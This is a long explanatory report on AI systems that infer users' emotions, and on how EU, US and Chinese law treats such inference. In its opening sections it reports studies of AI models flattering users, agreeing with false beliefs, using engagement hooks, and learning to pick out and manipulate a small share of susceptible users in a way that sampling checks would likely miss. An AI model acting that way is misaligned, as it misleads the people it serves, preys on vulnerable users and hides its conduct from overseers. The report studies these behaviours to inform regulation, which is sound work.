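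In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content, and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Some questions included a remark about the user's feelings or a wrong answer that the user believed.

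The warm models' error rate on plain questions was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no significant difference, which suggests that the models don't simply give way to any strong emotion. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points, nearly as large as the 12.1 points when the user also added an emotional remark.

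The users in this test put their sadness into words, so a rule about voices and faces would not have applied. If engineers could make a warm model unable to notice sadness, about 7 of the 12 points would presumably remain, because the training causes errors even when users express no sadness. Changing the training works better. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, accuracy mostly held steady or improved, even though those models could still tell when a user was sad.

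Memory can make an assistant more agreeable too. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked several models for advice on other people's disputes, with and without the students' histories, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too approving. A summary of the user, like those assistants store as memory, increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.1.

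Some of the increase in flattery seems to come from having any earlier conversation at all, rather than from knowing the user. Some models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Knowledge of the user did matter when the students asked for explanations of political topics. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those views correctly. This is the study's clearest case of sycophancy that depends on an inference, but the inference is about political beliefs, so a ban on inferring emotions wouldn't cover it. The students might also have called such tailored explanations good personalisation.

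### What flattery does, and whom it finds

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models were about 50% more likely than people to approve of what users said they had done. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

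The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that would disagree with them. After eight rounds, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering model mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be part of the reason. Participants still rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

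An assistant doesn't need a user model to flatter users. Nearly everyone who describes a quarrel would like to hear that they behaved well, so a model can give them what they want by approving of them all. Cheng and colleagues found that the effects held across personality, demographic background and attitudes to AI, which suggests that a company would gain little by choosing which users to flatter.

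Training can nevertheless teach a model to look for susceptible users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on users' thumbs-up ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The researchers hadn't asked the models to detect these users, but doing so earned more approval.

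This early experiment used simulated users, who may be easier to tell apart than real ones. Real users do reward flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' quality ratings show, so part of the incentive exists outside the simulation. Targeting also makes manipulation harder to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible and the model manipulates only them, someone who reads one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of seeing none of them.

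Keeping people talking usually takes less skill. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an obvious interest in keeping users from leaving. A user who types "I should get some sleep" has said they are leaving, and an app could answer every such message with a reproach or a new question without working out whether the user is lonely. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models for such tactics under the name "engagement hooks", which covers anything that prolongs a conversation or encourages return visits beyond what the user asked for. It also tests for flattery, claims to have human feelings, and offering the assistant as a replacement for human company.

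Huang and colleagues tested 26 models and found unwanted flattery in 54% of the checks for it. Models presented themselves as a substitute for other people in 63% of the checks for that behaviour. The researchers had selected or rewritten the messages to provoke such replies, so these are not the rates in everyday use. Over 19 months, the share of all checks in which models from Elon Musk's company xAI broke the test's rules fell from 67% to 14%. Nothing in the results suggests that xAI did this by making its models worse at understanding people. A company that can change its assistant's behaviour this much doesn't need to wait for a way to stop it inferring users' mental states.

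### What a ban would take away

A ban that worked perfectly would stop a chatbot from adapting its arguments to a hidden heart rate. A broader ban that also covered susceptibility might prevent the targeting in Williams and Carroll's simulation. A model that couldn't identify the susceptible 2% of users would have to try its tactics on everyone, and would probably lose more approval from the other 98% than it gained from the 2%.

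Most of the other harms would remain if assistants were barred from inferring users' mental states. An assistant can overwhelm users with factual claims, accurate or not, without knowing how they feel. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. An assistant could also still agree with a falsehood the user stated, or approve of whatever the user did to their flatmate. A rule against these harms would have to address the assistant's conduct.

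A ban could also remove the cue an assistant needs in order to be careful. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more mistakes when users expressed sadness, so hiding the sadness would have helped. A better-trained assistant could use the same cue to check that someone has understood a warning about their medicine, or to recognize when a question about bridges is about suicide.

Several of Huang and colleagues' rules also depend on reading the user. One requires an assistant to say that it is an AI when someone shows signs of taking it for a real person, which means inferring what they believe. Another forbids it to present itself as a replacement for human connection when someone is distressed. The models already do badly on both, and a model that couldn't recognise the belief or the distress couldn't tell when these rules applied. A company could avoid having to infer the belief by periodically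 reminding all users that they are talking to a program, but advising all users to call a friend would make little sense in many conversations, such as a request for a recipe.

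## Where does European law draw the line?

European law regulates both what AI systems infer about people and how the systems treat them. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, forbids some uses of AI to infer emotions. It separately forbids some kinds of manipulation, whether or not the system has inferred anyone's emotions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits what companies may do with information about people, including information they have inferred.

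### A ban at work and school, duties elsewhere

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since February 2025. A company that violates it faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Elsewhere, emotion recognition is generally lawful, but Annex III, point 1(c), classes it as "high-risk". The company that supplies such a system (the *provider*) must manage its risks, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Article 50(3) also requires the organisation that uses the system (the *deployer*) to tell people that they are exposed to it.

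Recital 44, one of the explanatory statements that precede the law's articles, gives two reasons for the ban, which correspond to the complaints about error and power. The science is doubtful, and employers and schools hold power over workers and students. The scientific doubts apply equally to a customer's face, so only the difference in power explains why the ban protects the supermarket cashier and not the shopper.

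The AI Act uses "infer" and "detect" loosely. Article 3(1), which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", so every AI system infers in this engineering sense. Recital 18 exempts the "mere detection" of a smile, but Recital 44, in the copy published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, calls for a ban on systems meant to "detect the emotional state" of people at work or in education. Since detection is sometimes forbidden and inference is sometimes allowed, what matters is whether the system arrives at an emotion, and courts need not settle the philosophical dispute about perceiving and inferring.

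### Where the five descriptions fall

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest official account of where the line falls. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But national regulators are supposed to draw on the guidelines, so they are the best guide to what those regulators will do.

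In the Commission's examples, observing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding from the smile that they are happy is. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer may not use software to infer from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is angry with customers.

The first two descriptions of the cancellation call are therefore permitted. Eight decibels is only a measurement, and the Commission lists a raised voice among the "readily apparent" expressions that a system may detect. The permission does not cover inferring an emotion from the raised voice, so the same loudness detector can be part of a lawful or an unlawful product.

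Reporting that "the caller sounds angry" counts as emotion recognition, as reporting that "the caller is angry" clearly does. The Commission warns companies not to get round the ban by talking about attitudes, and counts a finding that someone is showing "an angry attitude" as emotion recognition. Vendors therefore can't avoid the ban by arguing that their systems have learned only how voices sound to listeners. It also makes no difference whether a system compares a voice with stored templates of anger, which the Commission calls identifying, or has learned from data how to recognise anger, which it calls inferring.

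The forecast that the caller will stay for a discount is harder to classify. The Act's definition covers intentions as well as emotions, but all eleven examples in Recital 18 are emotions, and a caller can hardly have an intention about an offer nobody has made yet. The Commission does treat some forecasts of behaviour as emotion recognition, such as when a system infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent. But that system identifies fury first. A system can forecast that a caller will accept a discount without identifying any emotion, so its maker could reasonably argue that the definition doesn't apply.

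None of this leads to a ban for this caller. In the Commission's call-centre example, it is prohibited to track employees' anger through their voices but not customers' anger or impatience, even though both voices are on the same recording.

### Text outside, typing inside

Under Article 3(39), a system counts as an emotion recognition system only if it works from biometric data. The ban itself, in Article 5(1)(f), doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission reads the same requirement into it because the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotions from keystrokes but not software that infers them from written text.

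As far as this article is concerned, an employer may therefore use a program to look for resentment in every message its staff type, but may not measure how hard or fast they type for the same purpose. This only roughly matches the distinction between what people convey and what they reveal, since a sigh can be deliberate and a choice of words can reveal a lot unintentionally.

There is a decent argument that the Commission is wrong to limit the ban to biometric data. The drafters defined "emotion recognition system" to include a biometric requirement, then used the term in Article 50(3) but not in the ban, and lawyers usually presume that such differences are deliberate. An employer's power over its staff also doesn't depend on whether it reads their faces or their emails. On the Commission's side, Recital 44 describes the dangers of inferring emotions from biometric data and concludes that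 there should "therefore" be a ban. The Commission also argues that prohibitions carrying such high fines should be interpreted narrowly. Its reading is probably more likely to survive in court, but a company that builds a mood monitor for workplace chat is relying on a non-binding document.

An assistant that sees only the words "Fine. Just cancel it" in a call transcript is more naturally seen as working from text than from biometric data. The transcript comes from technical processing of a voice, but a person's words are not obviously a physical or behavioural characteristic in the sense the definition requires. If another model has listened to the call and added "customer seems annoyed", the system as a whole has used the voice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise treats AI systems that jointly influence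 a decision as one system, so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product up.

### For the purpose of, or capable of?

Under Article 3(39), a system counts as emotion recognition only if it exists "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions. A call-centre tool built to detect anger clearly meets that definition. A general voice model can recognise anger without that being its purpose, just as a human receptionist can.

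The European Commission makes this less clear in footnote 152 of its 2025 guidelines. For placing a system on the market, the footnote treats it as enough either that the system is one "to infer emotions" or that "the technology is capable of inferring emotions". Read literally, the second condition would cover every current voice model and, on the broader reading of the ban, every capable text model. The Commission is more practical elsewhere in the guidelines, where it says that employers and schools should not use a general-purpose system's emotion recognition where the ban applies, but accepts that the provider may not know where its customers will use the system. The provider can exclude the prohibited use in its terms, explain this in its instructions, and act when it learns of misuse.

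The European Commission's draft high-risk guidelines rely on purpose alone. A system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless the provider's intended purpose includes a use listed there. Writing "not for emotion recognition" in the manual may not be enough to avoid the list, because the Act's definition of intended purpose covers advertising, sales statements and technical documents as well as instructions. Google would have some difficulty disclaiming emotion recognition for a feature it sells as "Affective Dialog". A business that takes a general model and tells it to listen for annoyed callers can't rely on the supplier's manual either, because under Article 25 anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

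Because the definition includes "intentions", a literal reading could cover voice assistants that aren't advertised as detecting emotions. A model that takes in audio directly may use tone to work out what the speaker wants. The Commission presumably never meant to cover such models, but its nearest comment is about companion chatbots. It says these are not high-risk as such, though one intended to infer emotions or intentions from voice or video calls might be.

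### Bystanders, sickness and depression

Two passages in the 2025 guidelines make the scope of the ban less clear than its wording suggests. The first concerns employees who are monitored incidentally by a system aimed at other people. Software that detects aggression in a football crowd will also monitor the stewards, who are at work. The European Commission accepts that this "cannot be completely avoided" and puts such systems outside the prohibition because their main objective is not to assess employees. Deployers must still use safeguards and make sure that employees are not harmed as a result.

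A call centre could use the same argument if its software for detecting customers' anger also picks up its agents' voices. The argument is weaker for the maker of a workplace assistant, who might say that the product exists to answer questions and detects a worker's irritation only incidentally. The Commission's examples concern people the system wasn't aimed at, whereas the worker is the person the assistant is talking to.

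If courts did accept it, the restriction would fall mostly on what the employer does with the inference. The Commission takes a similar approach in another example, where a call centre may use emotion recognition to train its agents if the results don't reach the personnel department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. It also allows emotion recognition in role-play exercises for drama students and trainee teachers, provided the results can't affect their marks. In each case the software infers emotions at work or in education, and the Commission allows it because of how the results are used. The wording of Article 5(1)(f) offers little support for this, since it has exceptions only for medicine and safety.

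The second passage deals with illness. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, and the Commission adds that identifying whether someone is sick doesn't count either. A system that detects a lorry driver falling asleep is therefore allowed. Yet the Commission says that a system intended to detect burnout or depression in workplaces or education institutions "would remain prohibited". Depression is an illness, so detecting it ought to fall outside the definition or, failing that, within the medical exception.

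The two can be reconciled, because depression is not a physical state like fatigue, and a system could hardly detect it in a voice without picking up sadness or something close to it. For therapy, the Commission also limits the medical exception to certified medical devices. It does not let employers use the exception to monitor general wellbeing, presumably because they could use "wellbeing" as a pretext for surveillance. It does let them measure anxiety where a lapse of concentration would be dangerous, such as around hazardous machinery or chemicals, provided they use the data for nothing else. It also allows tools that help autistic employees and students, or people who are blind or deaf. The outcome is defensible, but the exception does little for an occupational health service that wants to find depressed workers early, unless the service relies on the words they write or say.

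### A duty in force, and others postponed

The duty to tell people has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued that July, explains that the deployer must give the notice by the time a person is first exposed to the system. The duty applies whether the software listens live or analyses a recording afterwards. The Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game that tells players the game records their faces and captures their emotions. For the cancellation call, a sentence in the opening announcement would probably be enough.

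Such a sentence gives the caller very little information. Article 50(3) doesn't require the company to explain why it is running the system, though data protection law does. A caller who knows that software is checking for anger still doesn't know whether sounding angry will help or hurt.

The July document refers readers to the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems for the meaning of "emotion recognition system". The Commission published those guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December. Deployers must already notify people, but the Commission may still change its detailed explanation of when they must do so.

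The draft at least leaves little doubt about purpose-built systems. Software that judges a customer's satisfaction from tone, pitch and volume is emotion recognition, whether the company uses it to gather statistics or to decide when to bring in a human agent. This holds even if the software doesn't try to identify the caller. A smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that they are bored or sad is also high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. The complaint about error applies to the watch much more than the complaint about power does, since the wearer holds the information.

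Being high-risk has few consequences for now. The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason for the delay, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) updated this October, is that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and only one had appeared by then. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education is still in force, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among nine prohibited practices.

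### Four assistants

The table applies the Commission's interpretation of the rules to four products. The last column assumes that inferring emotions is part of the product's purpose.

| Assistant | Infers emotions from words | Infers emotions from voice, face or typing rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Text assistant for the public | No emotion rule applies | Lawful with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
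| Voice assistant for customers | No emotion rule applies | Lawful with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Assistant for employees | No emotion rule applies, unless a court rejects the biometric limit | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Tutor that a school requires | No emotion rule applies, unless a court rejects the biometric limit | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

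The emotion rules barely apply to text assistants, the kind of conversational AI most people use. A text assistant can conclude from months of messages that someone is lonely, save a note saying so, and mention it later. Article 50(3) would not apply unless the assistant also started inferring emotions from the timing of the person's keystrokes.

Whether the voice assistant is an emotion recognition system depends on its purpose. It is one if a company sets it up to detect frustration and transfer angry callers to a person, much like the system in the Commission's draft. A company that uses the same model only to handle cancellations can argue that it has no such system, even though the model may detect the anger equally well and adjust its reply.

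An assistant for employees is legally riskier. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to cover home offices, freelancers, volunteers and job applicants. Its examples of prohibited systems include software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even though the usual aim would be to prevent conflict. A spoken assistant designed to detect exasperation in an employee's voice and slow down in response would seem to be prohibited too, even if it was meant to help. The assistant can still respond to the words if the employee says "I'm exasperated".

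Whether a tutor may use emotion recognition depends on who chose the tutor. A language-learning app may use it on someone studying at home by choice, but the same feature becomes unlawful when a school requires its students to use the app. A school's tutor may notice that a pupil has got four fractions wrong and typed "i dont get it", but it may not infer interest or attention from the pupil's face or voice. The Commission treats those inferences as prohibited, although neither interest nor attention is an emotion in the ordinary sense. Schools may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch them using forbidden material, because the Commission says that such a system doesn't infer emotions. However, the definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring intentions, and cheating is a matter of intention.

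The Act is less strict with people who use such tools on themselves or those around them. An autistic person who privately uses an emotion recognition system to understand other people has none of a deployer's duties, but the company that sells the system still has a provider's duties.

### What data protection law adds

The GDPR applies to both text and voice, and it covers conclusions about a person as well as recordings. In a 2017 case about an Irish trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, because opinions about a person count as well as facts. By the same reasoning, a company's note reading "customer seems annoyed" is that customer's personal data. The company needs a legal basis for making the note, must tell the customer what it is for, and must normally hand it over on request. Volunteers in the study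 by Dash and colleagues obtained their ChatGPT memories through such requests.

Stricter rules protect "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may process these only on narrow grounds such as explicit consent. Emotions are not on the list, and Fosch-Villaronga, Sears and Zard (2023) argue that this leaves people without comprehensive protection and developers unsure how to comply. Biometric data are on the list only when a company uses them to identify someone uniquely, so a recording of a caller's voice analysed only for anger doesn't qualify on that ground. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does.

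An inference can still bring ordinary information into a special category. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required some people in public positions to declare their interests. The authorities published part of the declarations online. These could name a spouse or partner, which would let a reader deduce the person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data from which such a fact can be deduced counts as processing special-category data. A year later, in a case involving Meta, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct or whether the company meant to obtain it.

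An assistant's memory could easily meet that description. A note that a user has stopped seeing friends and can't get out of bed before noon doesn't explicitly mention health, but most readers would suspect depression. Under the GDPR, the company may need explicit consent to keep the note, regardless of what the memory feature was for. A note that the same user is furious at an airline gets only the ordinary protection. This part of the GDPR applies based on what an inference is about, whereas the AI Act's rule depends on the kind of signal the inference came from.

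The ruling's reach is less clear. Deducing someone's sexual orientation from a spouse's name takes one step, whereas a language model can make a weak guess about health or politics from almost any long conversation. If the possibility of deduction were enough, nearly everything people tell an assistant would be special-category data, and companies would probably respond by asking users to consent to all of it in one very long form.

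### When a company uses what it infers

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act deals with conduct. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to a harmful degree. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause or be likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition does not depend on biometric data, so it applies fully to text assistants.

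The European Commission gives an example close to the cancellation call. A system that openly analyses customers' emotions to support them better is engaging in persuasion, while one that secretly infers emotions to offer people more expensive products when they are most likely to buy "engages in manipulation". But manipulation is prohibited only above the threshold of significant harm, and keeping a subscription for another few months is unlikely to reach it. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, so it would probably be more useful to a customer whom a retention bot has worn down.

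The provision does cover manipulation that the provider never intended, which the emotion rules miss. The Commission includes systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or by exploiting human feedback, as Williams and Carroll's models did with simulated users. If a released assistant did the same and caused serious harm, its provider couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody had asked for the manipulation.

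Many practices still fall below the threshold, though. The Commission doesn't expect significant harm from a companion chatbot that uses emotional technology to keep people more engaged, provided it doesn't otherwise manipulate them in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. It takes the same view of a music service that picks songs to suit listeners' inferred moods, provided it doesn't play them too many depressing ones. Article 5(1)(b) forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, so it doesn't cover a passing low mood alone.

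### Too little, or too much

In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion calling for a general ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for certain well-specified health and research purposes. The Board brings together national privacy regulators, and the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, also criticised the proposal for treating most emotion recognition as low or minimal risk and requiring companies only to inform people. The final Act goes much further, but its high-risk duties have been postponed, so for now a company that analyses its customers' emotions is again mainly required to inform them.

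Some critics reject the technology itself. In comments to the Dutch data protection authority, the American privacy group EPIC (2024) argued that emotion recognition systems are "categorically flawed" and violate fundamental rights. EPIC calls them flawed because they rely on a weak claim, that facial expressions correspond closely to emotions across all cultures. This objection is sound for software that analyzes faces but weaker for an assistant that works from a long transcript. EPIC's point about mass surveillance by employers and schools would hold however accurate the software became.

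Opponents of the ban think regulators have listened too much to critics of emotion recognition. Genetic Literacy Project's *EU poised to crack down on AI ‘emotion recognition’ capability, fearing abuse* (2023) calls a crackdown a mistake and says most of the criticism is misguided because it ignores the technology's potential benefits. The Act's exceptions for medical and safety uses partly answer this objection, but they don't cover an AI tutor that could tell from a child's voice that the child was about to give up. Labour lawyers have a more modest complaint. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes the scope of the ban and its exceptions as "not entirely straightforward", and the examples above support this.

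The data protection bodies' proposal would have been simpler, at least for dedicated emotion detectors. They objected to inferring the emotions of "a natural person", the phrase Article 5(1)(f) now uses. A ban in those terms, with no biometric limit, would apply to typed chat in every setting, so an assistant that read "I'm furious" and apologised would have needed a health or research exemption.

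## What do other laws forbid, and what do they require assistants to detect?

Illinois's ban on AI emotion detection isn't limited to biometric data, as the EU's is, but it binds only therapists. The state's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". New York, California and China require companion chatbots to respond when users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a chatbot can hardly do that without looking for those signs.

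### The Illinois ban

The EU's Recital 18 uses "detection" for the harmless step of noticing a smile, but Illinois uses "detect" for what it forbids. The Illinois Act doesn't mention faces, voices or biometric data, so it covers the words in a transcript as well as the sound of a recording. It also applies to "mental states", not just emotions. If those include wants, scheduling software detects a mental state when it works out that a client wants to move Tuesday's appointment. The Act expressly lets therapists use AI for scheduling, so a court would presumably read the phrase more narrowly.

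The ban applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other licensed professions. It apparently doesn't apply to psychiatrists, because the Act's catch-all for other therapists excludes physicians. It also doesn't bind the company behind a general chatbot. A separate rule forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act therefore doesn't restrict how a company infers its users' moods if the company doesn't offer therapy. The Act entirely exempts religious counselling, peer support and public self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

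The Act lets a therapist use an AI-generated treatment plan after reviewing and approving it, but makes no such allowance for detecting emotions. This is hard to reconcile with its permission for therapists to use AI to prepare therapy notes and to track clients' progress in anonymised data, with the client's written consent if the software works from a recorded or transcribed session. Therapy notes usually mention how the client felt. Software could probably write "client said she has felt hopeless since March", because that only reports what she said, but "client seemed hopeless" looks like the detection that the Act forbids.

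In the blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, levon003, who stresses that they are not a lawyer, reads the ban as covering any system that infers a patient's mental state from a session transcript. They add that it might also cover standard moderation filters in online communities run by mental-health professionals, since some filters are meant to detect what a writer intends.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. It can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act doesn't give clients a right to sue.

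### Lie detectors

Since 1988, the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act has forbidden most private employers to use lie detectors on staff or job applicants, with limited exceptions for polygraphs. Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe and intend, so this is a ban on one kind of inference about mental states.

The statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Definitions*, names several devices, including the polygraph and the voice stress analyser, and adds any similar device "that is used, or the results of which are used" to give a diagnostic opinion on someone's honesty. A heart-rate monitor, ordinary on a treadmill, may therefore count as a lie detector when an interviewer uses it to judge honesty. The AI Act's high-risk rules start from the supplier's intended purpose, but the American definition depends on how people use the device, so a disclaimer in the manual is less useful.

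The Labor Department's regulations in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, are stricter about voices. A system that uses voice stress analysis counts as a lie detector "whether or not an opinion on honesty or dishonesty is specifically rendered". A product that only graphs vocal tension and leaves the manager to decide who is lying is therefore still a lie detector. It is less clear whether the rule covers a general voice model that detects tension in an employee's voice, because nobody sells such a model as a stress analyser.

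The definition excludes handwriting analysis and written and oral honesty tests, even if a machine scores the tests. An employer may apparently have a chatbot ask applicants about theft and rate their typed answers for honesty. The European Commission reads a similar gap for words into the AI Act's workplace ban.

The regulations also forbid employers from faking a test, or even placing an unconnected polygraph in the room where they interrogate an employee. An unconnected machine can't infer anything, so this rule must be about the pressure on the employee. Employers also may not ask for the results of a police polygraph. Because the law regulates what employers do, it doesn't have to define when a machine's reading becomes a conclusion about someone's mind.

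### Heat from a house

The US Supreme Court came closer to that question in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). According to the opinions published by FindLaw, a federal agent in a car outside Danny Kyllo's Oregon home pointed a thermal imager at it in 1992 and found that the garage roof and a side wall were unusually warm. The agent concluded, correctly, that Kyllo was growing marijuana under powerful lamps. The Court held, five to four, that using the imager was a search, for which the police normally need a warrant.

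Justice Stevens, dissenting, argued that the imager had measured only the outside of the house and that the agents had inferred what was happening inside. He thought it "quite absurd" to call thought processes a search. Justice Scalia replied for the majority that this reasoning would excuse even radar that works through walls, since somebody has to interpret its output too. But the majority agreed in a footnote that an inference by itself is not a search, so the justices disagreed about whether the measurement was one.

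Stevens and Scalia also disagreed about measuring loudness. In an earlier case, the police had recorded a suspect's conversation from outside a phone booth. Stevens thought a device that reported only the relative volume of sound leaving the booth would have been acceptable. Scalia thought it would be unacceptable if the police could otherwise have learned the volume only by being in the booth. In the cancellation call, the 8 decibels are the least intrusive of the five descriptions, and EU law lets companies record them freely. But on Scalia's approach, even a bare measurement can be intrusive, depending on where the device gets its information.

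The case does not directly apply to a company's assistant, because the constitutional rule on searches restrains the government, and the caller chose to ring the company. But it does show a limit that anyone drafting a ban should avoid. The majority restricted its rule, at least provisionally, to technology "not in general public use". Stevens called this perverse, since the threat to privacy grows as more people get the equipment. Software that can interpret a tone of voice is already in general public use, so a ban with that limit would not cover it.

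### Brain data and everything else

Several American states now protect "neural data", information about activity in the nervous system. These laws try to protect mental states by protecting one source of evidence about them. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the first four states' definitions.

| State | What counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Excludes data inferred from "nonneural information" |
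| Montana | Much the same, plus data captured by neurotechnology | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate |
| Connecticut | Measurements of the brain or spinal cord | Excludes the other nerves |
| Colorado | Measurements of the brain, spinal cord or other nerves | Applies only if the data help to identify someone |

California applies its stricter protection to neural data only when a company uses the data to infer characteristics of a person. A chat assistant that concludes from six months of messages that someone is depressed makes such an inference, but the protection doesn't apply because the messages aren't neural data.

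Victory objects that a company can combine heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech to infer an emotion, and that the result may reveal more than a direct reading from the nervous system. But without the exclusions, a broad enough definition would make every keystroke sensitive, because typing involves nerves. Victory suggests that lawmakers specify the uses or outcomes that concern them.

Some 2026 bills try to close the gap. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some proposals count information derived from non-neural sources, such as behaviour, as neural data, while others exclude it. Typing a message is behaviour, so the broader proposals, read literally, might treat an assistant's guess that a user is sad as neural data, even though nobody measured the user's brain. Disputes over this could be expensive, because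 bills in Illinois and Vermont would let individuals sue, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026).

### Duties to notice

New York's rules for AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer a companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm". The companion must refer the user to a crisis service if it detects either. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

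*New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, also defines "emotional recognition algorithms". The definition covers emotional signals in text as well as in sound and video, so it includes the sentiment analysis that the EU's definition leaves out. But the law doesn't restrict these algorithms and mentions them only as a possible component of an AI companion.

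California's SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to have a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicidal content and refers users to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued. An earlier version, described in a bill analysis for the California Legislature, would have required them to report how often they *detected* suicidal ideation. Referrals are much easier to count because they appear on a screen, while a detection is a conclusion inside a system.

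China's rules are broader. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. The final text, available in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), sets out different responses for different conditions:

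- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as attempting suicide, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the service must display a reminder that they are talking to AI.

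The concern about dependence has some basis. *Heart meets bot* (2026), an article in Beijing Review, describes a survey of 8,563 Chinese schoolchildren in which 35.2% said they chatted with AI or confided in it. Among the young AI users, 21.5% said they would rather talk to AI than to real people.

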